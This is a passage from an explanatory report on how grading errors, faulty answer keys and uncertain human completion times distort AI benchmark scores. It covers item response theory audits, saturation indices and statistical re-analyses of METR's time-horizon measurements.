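MathArena made the judge's task easier in another benchmark, BrokenArXiv. It asks models to prove plausible statements that the team derived from recent mathematics papers and altered to make them false. Any claimed proof of the statement as given must be wrong, so the judge does not have to check the mathematics, only whether the model claimed to prove the statement, changed it or refused.

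## Signs of grader error in the pattern of scores

Expert audits are slow, but some grader errors produce suspicious patterns in the scores. A benchmark score is an average, so two models with the same score can pass different items. Evaluators who record which items each model passed can search for these patterns before paying anyone to read the answers.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, uses the record of passes and fails to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is:

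P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example item with a discrimination of about 2.45. By the formula, a model one unit above that item's difficulty passes 92% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 8%. With a discrimination of 0.3, the figures would be 57% and 43%, so the item would be little help in telling which model is better. METR's time horizons use a similar curve, with human completion time in place of difficulty.

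Discrimination should be positive. If it is negative, stronger models fail the item more often than weaker ones, and a wrong answer key is one possible cause. Suppose the key to a four-option question names the wrong option. A weak model that guesses at random will match the key 25% of the time, while a strong model that picks the correct answer 90% of the time will match it at most 10% of the time.

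Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if the total score captures everything a benchmark measures about a model, every item must correlate positively with the total. An item that doesn't is either faulty or measures something different from the rest.

The item-rest correlation, which measures how closely passing an item tracks the score on all the other items, is a simple way to look for items that may be misgraded. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates it for MMLU questions. One question had a correlation of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative because some models that did well on the rest of the test missed them.

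The table shows the calculation for five invented models, listed from oldest to newest.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score | Score with item 4's key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | fail | fail | pass | 25% | 0% |
| B | pass | fail | fail | pass | 50% | 25% |
| C | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% | 50% |
| D | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% | 100% |
| E | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% | 100% |
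| Item-rest correlation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −0.84 | | |

The score stops rising at model C. The three models that pass item 4 are the three weakest on the other items. This problem is not visible in the pass rates, because items 2 and 4 have the same one, three models out of five. If D and E gave the same answer to item 4 and a specialist confirms that it is right, their scores rise to 100%, C's falls to 50%, and the plateau at 75% disappears.

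Item 3 is sound, but its correlation is zero because item 4 has the wrong key, which distorts the score item 3 is compared with. Correcting the key raises item 3's correlation to 0.84. One wrong key would barely matter among hundreds of items, but many wrong keys could make each other harder to spot.

A negative correlation does not prove that the key is wrong. The two-parameter formula assumes that a better model is more likely to pass each item, but *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which items they do well on. If D and E are bad at the topic of item 4, 75% is the right score for both.

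Five models are also far too few for a real analysis. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmarks, models and fitting methods. They found that the methods that could handle large benchmarks often gave unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. The estimates also describe an item only in relation to the models tested (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026), so an item that looked ordinary can look suspicious when a new generation of models is tested.

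### How often a suspicious item is really faulty

Truong and colleagues used correlations between items to pick the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, then had people with relevant knowledge check them. The reviewers confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of a benchmark's 50 items. One was a school maths question where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which understated what models could do. Another, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird got better marks than models that understood the request.

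Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran a larger search, covering 114 models and 20,986 items from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Four of the seven test how well a model can pick the better of several responses. Land and Bikel used a version of the formula with two more parameters:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, allows for lucky guesses. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model would pass. A sound item should have a ceiling near 1 however hard it is. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if the ceiling of 0 fitted the results better.

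This flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, excluding items where either answer was defensible. Of all 874, 81% had labels that were wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

Those hit rates depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which judged each label after reading other models' arguments for and against it. GPT-5.4 could share the mistakes of the strong models whose disagreement with the key had raised suspicion. Leaving it out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but all the models could still share a bias. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a debatable label.

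They traced the faults to three sources:

- **Mechanical labelling rules.** One benchmark pairs a very short "good" response with a long "bad" one to test whether models prefer style to substance. In one pair, the "good" response to a request for a program only restated the request, while the "bad" one contained working code.
- **Errors copied from older benchmarks.** One question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key gives 150, and the right answer, 240, is not among the options.
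- **Items with no single best answer.** A carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 or $105, depending on how one reads the phrase.

Item response theory can't assess an item that every model fails, because the results contain no variation to fit. Land and Bikel set aside 27 such items and read them by hand. They judged 22 mislabelled and five debatable, so none was simply hard. In the *MMGist* study of questions with images, only 27.8% of the items that every model failed were defective. The difference probably comes from the number of models. Land and Bikel had over a hundred models and only two to four options per item, so at least one model should guess a hard item correctly by luck, whereas *MMGist* had just 12 models.

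The flagging method is also less accurate with fewer models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong labels. This fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven, slightly worse than the 75% from counting how many models disagreed with the key. A team with results for only a few frontier models gains little from using the method instead of a simple count.

Faulty items can also reveal inflated scores. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark labels in training, or its training data may have had the same quirks, but the pattern of scores isn't enough to tell which.

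### Evidence from answer probabilities

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) needed only three small open models because they looked at the probability each model assigned to every option. They took 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and replaced the wrong options with city names. This should make the right answer obvious, and the models' accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%. Song and Park flagged questions that the models still got wrong.

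Only 30 failures remained, and the method itself had caused 21 of them. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a mammal, every city is a correct answer. The other nine questions had possible faults, including three wrong answer keys.

Experts had found nine faulty questions in a set of 373 from MMLU. The method flagged two of them and no others. Adding a language model that looked for unclear wording raised the number caught to four, but also produced seven false alarms. The low catch rate makes sense because a wrong answer key can still look more plausible than Paris or Tokyo. The method is an inexpensive way to find a few glaring errors, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the questions are sound.

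### What the saturation survey could not distinguish

Akhtar and colleagues' survey of 60 benchmarks used only the leading models' total scores, which are easier to obtain than item-level records. Their saturation index is:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the expected noise in the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when noise could explain the whole difference. The 29 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues counted as highly saturated had an index of at least 0.7.

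The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items. For a benchmark of 1,000 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, this gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. Using the actual number of items gives 0.0005, which is in the lowest category. When they tried the actual numbers, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five categories.

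The index also cannot show why scores have bunched together. Akhtar and colleagues list as possible causes limits of the models, noise, a test too coarse to detect differences, and faults in the benchmark, and acknowledge that genuine saturation is often hard to tell from these. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, and those 40 were more saturated than the rest. But they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9 for the others. The faults may have caused the bunching, or people may have had longer to find faults in the older benchmarks.

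### Estimating ability from transcripts

Two models that both solve every item may solve them in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether those differences reveal ability, using old results to simulate saturation. For each half-year, the researchers took items that the three best earlier models had all solved. A language-model judge saw only transcripts of correct solutions and compared the new models' transcripts with those of earlier models of known ability. The researchers used the judge's preferences to predict how the new models would do on harder items.

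Across 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26 on the ability scale, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. The improvement over this baseline was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

The method failed in early 2025, when companies released the first large group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judge's estimates for five of them were 2.1 to 3.0 units below their measured ability in mathematics, so a trend line drawn from those estimates would have missed much of a sharp rise. The measured ability also came from answer keys, on harder items where wrong keys are likely to be more common, so this method can't independently check the keys.

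### Testing a flat curve

Four tests can help show whether a plateau comes from the models or from the grader, though each can mislead.

Evaluators can check whether a plateau comes from the grader by running saved answers through a second grader, at little cost. In the olympiad experiment described earlier, replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6.5 points, which suggested that the original grader was making errors. But a second grader can also raise scores because it is too lenient. Llama 4 Maverick would have raised scores on university proofs by passing about three quarters of the ones that experts had failed. And if both graders use the same faulty answer key, the plateau will remain and the models will wrongly appear to be the cause.

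**Do strong models agree with each other against the key?** This pattern, item 4 in the table, can come from an error in the key or from a mistake the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. An evaluator who trusted the majority over the key would have changed about one correct key in six to a wrong answer.

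A model's consistency doesn't show whether the model or the answer key is wrong, either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) ran GPT-4.1 50 times on each question from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong by the key 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the 46 questions they shared, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, about twice as often as expected by chance. Ding notes that a few GPQA keys may themselves be wrong. Land and Bikel's method flagged six GPQA items, which they treated as false alarms because experts had checked the test. They suggest that weak models guessed on these items while strong ones converged on a tempting wrong option, which produces the same pattern of scores as a bad key.

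Agreement is better evidence when there are many possible answers, as with the long decimals in *TheoPhysEval*.

If newer models pull ahead on a fresh, harder set of questions in the same subject, the old benchmark had probably stopped measuring their progress. But the new set can have grading errors too. When MMLU-Pro expanded questions to ten options, one about the path of a falling object ended up with a key of 198.7 metres, although the correct answer, 209.1, was also on the list. Enough errors like that would keep scores flat on the new set as well. Grading errors can also create a false gap between models. PHYBench's matching program put Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, but the gap disappeared after the physics audit.

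**Do the remaining errors survive expert review?** Expert review is expensive, so it makes sense to start with items that cheaper methods have flagged. Reviewers without the right expertise may uphold a wrong answer key, which makes a grading error look like a limit of the models. Reviewing only some models' failures can also favour those models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, had this problem after reviewers checked answers marked wrong from just a few models. Checking all 18,866 distinct answers marked wrong was not feasible, so the researchers also reviewed every one that had appeared at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and re-graded every model. Even this can miss a correct answer that only the newest model gives.

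## Timing people on tasks of hours and days

A reviewer can often check a rejected answer in less time than it took to produce. But measuring time horizons requires people to do the tasks from start to finish, so the human work grows in proportion to the length of the tasks. By late 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a week.

### From human times to a time horizon

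In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were steps that take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from one minute to around 30 hours. One 56-minute HCAST task was to work out from examples how data was converted from one format to another, then write a program to do it. The other seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, designed to take an expert about eight hours each.

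METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of experience, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools it gives the models and asks them to work as quickly as they can.

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of only the people who succeeded. For three people, that is the cube root of their times multiplied together. Times of 20, 40 and 80 hours give a length of 40 hours. The ordinary average is about 47 because the slowest person affects it more.

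When a task has no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for faults. In the original paper's data, 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks had estimated times.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. A technical note from METR (2026) gives the formula for reading a time horizon off the curve at any success rate p:

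time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls with task length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones, which implies a β of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours should pass 89% of one-hour tasks and 26% of 40-hour tasks.

The success rate on any particular task can be far from the curve. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a benchmark has only a few tasks of a given length, the estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks those are.

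### Whose time the scale measures

Contractors begin each task knowing little about the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues also timed people on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio applied to the main tasks, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take someone who knew the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. The ratio for the main tasks is probably smaller, because METR designs them to need little background knowledge.

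The ratio would change the doubling time on METR's chart only if it differed between short and long tasks. A ratio that was the same at every length would only move the trend line up or down.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small group of people that is biased towards its own peers. The criticism of the group's size is fair, because METR's contractors made 558 attempts at the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286, an average of fewer than three successes per task.

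The evidence of bias is weaker. An effective altruism group in New Zealand shared one of METR's recruitment notices, *Contractor Software Engineers*, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. But METR said it would judge applicants on a sample task and would not require formal credentials.

### The cost of timing people

The notice offered $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Lee gives METR's minimum rate as $50 an hour. The table shows the cost at these rates of timing three people on each of 50 tasks.

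| Length of each task | Hours of work | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour | Cost at $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | $7,500 | $15,000 | $37,500 |
| 8 hours | 1,200 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million |
| 160 hours | 24,000 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | $6 million |

The human attempts in the original paper took 2,529 hours in total, so the 40-hour row alone would take more than twice that many hours.

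These figures assume that every attempt succeeds, but only 51% did on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Timing three successes on each 40-hour task would then take about six attempts per task and cost nearly $1.2 million in total at $100 an hour, if failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones. The success rate may well be lower on week-long tasks, since people have more time to get stuck or give up.

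Even $1.2 million is small next to what AI companies spend, and METR can reuse the human times for every later model. Finding the people may be the harder problem. METR's notice asked contractors for at least 16 hours of work, on their own schedule. A 40-hour task takes two and a half times that minimum, and a 160-hour task takes ten times.

Motivation also matters more over several days. If a contractor loses interest halfway through a week-long task, METR still has to pay them but gets no usable completion time. If the slower workers are the ones who give up, METR will underestimate the task's length and therefore models' time horizons. But people also quit for reasons unrelated to the task, so treating every failure as evidence of a longer task would lead to overestimates.

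A separate METR study of how much AI speeds up software developers required them to do some of their work without AI, which many developers no longer want to do. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that its data probably understated the speed-up and that its method had become unreliable. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took.

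The same reluctance could affect the human completion times used to calculate the time horizon. As more professionals rely on AI, those willing to spend a week working without it may become less typical of their field. They could be slower than their colleagues, or faster if they have kept up skills that others have lost.

One alternative is to compare people using different AI models, so that nobody has to work unaided. For the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning (giving an existing model further training) run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

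This design compares two models without timing a human working alone, so it can't place either model on the time-horizon scale. It also needs new participants for each new model, whereas the time a person takes on a fixed task only has to be measured once. The pilot covered a single task, and the speed-up could be quite different on another.

### Which tasks METR can use

Every task in METR's original set had to have a result that software could score, such as a bug that no longer occurs or a file with the right contents. On some tasks the software gives a score between 0 and 1, and METR sets the passing score by hand.

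METR also needed tasks that an outsider could finish within a time limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks usually need much less background knowledge than work in the middle of a larger project. METR had at least one person complete each task to confirm that it was possible. Many of those people were METR's own staff, so METR left these attempts out of the human times.

These requirements get harder to meet as tasks get longer. A program can easily check a ten-minute bug fix, but a month of work often involves other people, changing requirements and results that somebody has to judge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, notes that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring and often demand very reliable work. The long tasks that meet METR's requirements are probably tidier than most long work, and models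 did better on METR's tidier tasks than on messier ones of the same length.

Human timing also limits METR's measurements of short tasks. METR does not report time horizons at a 99% success rate, partly because this would need many very short tasks, for which reliable human times are harder to get. By the formula above, a model with a 12-hour time horizon at 50% would have a time horizon of only about 3.5 minutes at 99%.

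### Too few long tasks

Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number that took at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. By February, the enlarged set was nearly saturated.

Thirty-one tasks are too few to separate strong models well. With a β of 0.86, doubling a model's time horizon from 12 to 24 hours should raise its pass rate from 59% to 72% on eight-hour tasks and from 31% to 45% on 30-hour tasks. But a pass rate measured on 31 tasks is typically about nine points too high or too low because of which tasks METR happened to include. A doubling is a large improvement on METR's chart, but the resulting gain in pass rate is only about one and a half times that error.

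This explains most of the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice as long as the hardest tasks in the set, which take people about 30 hours. One of those tasks is to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for the model from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

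The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, or roughly 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November. It is therefore too wide to show whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the same day it published an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from Anthropic. Above 16 hours, a flat stretch and a sudden rise on the chart would be equally weak evidence that the pace of progress had changed.

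Even before that, many people had overstated how precise the measurements were, according to a January note by one of the original paper's main researchers (METR, 2026).

### Estimated times

Estimating how long a task would take is much cheaper than paying someone to do it, but errors in the estimates can change the measured rate of progress. The 2025 version of METR's paper gives a possible example. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the software repairs described earlier, for which software engineers had estimated the human times. The resulting time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

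METR's researchers suspect that the engineers underestimated the easiest repairs. The engineers were asked to imagine someone who had already spent a few hours learning the software, and METR's contractors took longer than predicted, especially on easy tasks. If one model can do tasks that really take 30 minutes and a later model can do tasks that take four hours, task length has doubled three times. If the easier tasks are estimated at only 10 minutes, the same progress looks like about 4.6 doublings, and the doubling time seems a third shorter than it is. Memorised answers may also have made progress look faster, since OpenAI later found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs.

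Some researchers use language models to estimate how long tasks take people. On one set of machine-learning tasks, time horizons calculated this way doubled roughly every five months, close to the seven months in METR's original paper. The similarity is only weak evidence that the estimates were right, because the doubling time would have been the same if they had all been three times too long.

*BRIDGE* (2026) infers how long tasks take humans from which tasks models pass and fail. It first estimates how difficult each task is for models, with a method similar to item response theory, and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. After fitting this line on tasks with known human times, it can convert the difficulty of any new task into a time. If each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by four, for example, a task two units harder than a one-hour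 task would get an estimate of 16 hours. Time horizons on this scale doubled about every six months.

The method is cheap and can cover benchmarks that nobody has timed, but it makes grading errors harder to notice. If a one-hour task has a faulty test that rejects every correct solution, all models will fail it, and the method will estimate from its difficulty that people need much longer than an hour. If people had been timed on the task, it would stand out as a short one that strong models unexpectedly fail. Difficulty is also a poor guide to human time for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which Fithian found were almost equally hard for models.

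### The November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation by adding longer tasks, known as TH2, in an update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, these tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. METR still timed some people, but the longest part of the scale appears to depend more on estimates than the older part does. The update also included tasks that need judgement, on which models did much worse.

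*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results as reported by The Information, a technology news site. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks the best models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A rough calculation shows how much errors in the estimated times could change the measured trend. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had one of 40 hours, the doubling time between them was about four months. If METR's times for the longest tasks were twice as long as they should be, GPT-6 Astra's real time horizon would be 20 hours and the doubling time more than nine months. If they were half as long as they should be, its real time horizon would be 80 hours and the doubling time about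 two and a half months. A real trend line uses many more models, so one bad estimate would matter less, but errors shared by all the longest tasks would still bend its upper end.

Some evidence for the fast pace predates the new tasks. METR reported in a January note that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or doubled every 3.5 months. Time horizons had reached about five hours by then, a range where METR had more measured human times. The new tasks therefore did not create the faster trend, although they could be hiding a recent change in it.

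It would be difficult to keep up with this pace by timing people. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year, which would take the best time horizon from 40 hours to 400. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks of that length would cost $6 million at $100 an hour, even if every attempt succeeded. A contractor working ten hours a week would need 40 weeks to finish one task, and by then the best time horizon would have grown almost sixfold.

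## Statistical re-analyses of the time-horizon data

METR publishes each model's passes and fails, along with the length METR assigned to each task, so other people can redo its calculations with different assumptions. Their results agree fairly well on how fast time horizons have grown, but much less on how long any particular model's horizon is.

### From human time to difficulty

METR's method assumes that tasks get harder for models by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans need to complete them. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and used a spline, a flexible curve, to model how difficulty rises with human time. The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

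Under this approach, a model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches the difficulty that the model can handle half the time. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the time horizon.

To test the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. It was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same answers for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore affects estimates for GPT-4-era models but does little to explain the rise since then.

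By coincidence, the problem mostly doesn't affect METR's published chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the points matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. The chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are unreliable in the flat range.

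The analysis also shows that METR gains little precision by repeating attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. This actually happens 83% of the time, so further attempts mostly repeat the first result, and the precision of a time-horizon estimate depends mainly on the number of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in this set. Difficulty could level off again or rise steeply across the much longer tasks that METR added in November.

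### Errors in the human times

METR calculates time horizons as if each task's length were known exactly. In a March 2026 technical note, it estimated the likely error in these lengths by comparing different people's completion times on the same task and by comparing estimated lengths with later measurements. According to METR, 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

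When ErnestScribbler carried this kind of uncertainty through to the results, the confidence intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, a small change next to their existing width. An error shared by all of METR's participants would matter more. If they were all slower or faster than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ from each other, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28.

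METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. Counting them raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the right correction is probably smaller because, as METR notes, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

Correcting for random errors in task times lowers the highest time-horizon estimates. A task that METR lists at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with an overestimated time than a longer one with an underestimated time, because few tasks take that long. Passing it therefore tends to inflate a model's estimated horizon.

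METR estimated the size of this effect by adding extra random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to lengths with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. The method is shaky because it extends a trend into a range with no data, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

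If the corrections for failed attempts and random error could be multiplied, Opus 4.6's time horizon would be about 10 or 11 hours, close to the original estimate. Nobody has fitted both corrections together, and the match could easily be luck.

### The shape of the success curve

METR's logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Strong models sometimes do, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50%.

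METR showed how large this effect can be by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. If faulty tasks caused some of the real failures, then false rejects were inflating the 50% horizon, whereas they usually lower a percentage score.

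A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. The code penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. This is probably why METR lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on held-out tasks gives every model the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian also used it as their point of comparison. This curve is less sensitive to random error in the task lengths, so the correction for Opus 4.6 is 6% instead of 36%.

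The choice of tasks affected the estimates about as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the difference came from research-engineering tasks, including four that Opus 4.5 had passed in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 passed in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at making programs run better, and a few tasks of that kind were enough to move the estimate by nearly five hours.

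### Horizons at 80% and 99%

The 80% time horizon is even more sensitive, partly because it has two possible meanings. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it passes 80% of all tasks of that length. Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the second figure.

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted a model that separates the two definitions. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss got about 110 minutes by the first and 5 by the second, while METR's published figure was 42. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had confused errors in estimated human times with real differences in difficulty, which would make the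 5-minute figure too low. None of these figures is a dependable guide to what a model does reliably.

A 99% horizon can't be measured when the grader ceiling is below 99%. In METR's example, 2% of tasks are broken, so the ceiling is 98% at every task length and every model's measured 99% horizon is zero.

The table applies this to a model with a 12-hour horizon, using the typical slope from METR's original paper and assuming that the broken tasks reject every answer and are spread evenly across all task lengths.

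| Required success rate | Horizon with no broken tasks | Horizon with 2% broken |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 11.4 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | about 3.5 minutes | none |

If 2% of tasks are broken, the 50% horizon hardly changes, which is a good reason for METR to use it as the headline figure. But the audits of coding benchmarks found serious faults in far more than 2% of tasks. Even with no broken tasks, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, more than the whole enlarged set contains.

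### Comparing models with human reliability

People also fail long tasks, so a fixed 50% threshold may be an odd definition of human-level performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's paid participants. This gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 4.5 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at the 50% threshold.

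The same method gives 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's ordinary estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes.

The calculation fits one success curve to the model and another to the people, then finds where they cross. It uses log-odds, which fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₂(length in minutes)

α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is the change in those log-odds each time task length doubles. For METR's participants, α is 2.55 and β is about −0.38. For Opus 4.5, METR's estimate implies an α of about 3.3, and β is about −0.40.

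The model therefore starts about 0.75 ahead and loses 0.02 of its lead with each doubling of task length. Dividing the lead by the loss gives the number of doublings before people catch up:

doublings = (α of model − α of people) / (β of people − β of model)

With unrounded figures, the answer is 38.7 doublings. Starting from one minute, that is 444 billion minutes.

The result depends on a difference of 0.02 between two slopes, both estimated with error. METR's human curve implies that people complete only about 22% of 16-hour tasks, a figure METR has played down because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people completed 50% of them, their log-odds of success would fall by only about 0.26 with each doubling of task length. Opus 4.5's lead over humans would then shrink by 0.14 with each doubling and disappear after about five doublings, at 35.9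 minutes.

This change reverses the order of the models. Compared with METR's participants, Opus 4.5 has a horizon about a billion times as long as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is 440 minutes. Compared with the stronger hypothetical people, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is slightly ahead, at 39.4 minutes.

The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally, but argues that imperfect human data are a better standard than an arbitrary 50%. The post is right that nobody has shown people pass half of all month-long tasks. METR's human curve, extended that far, gives about 3%. But a measure that divides by the gap between two slopes becomes unstable when models approach human performance, which is when a comparison would be most useful.

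Under the new definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. Much of the faster growth comes from the shrinking gap between the slopes.

### Why the slope moves less than the level

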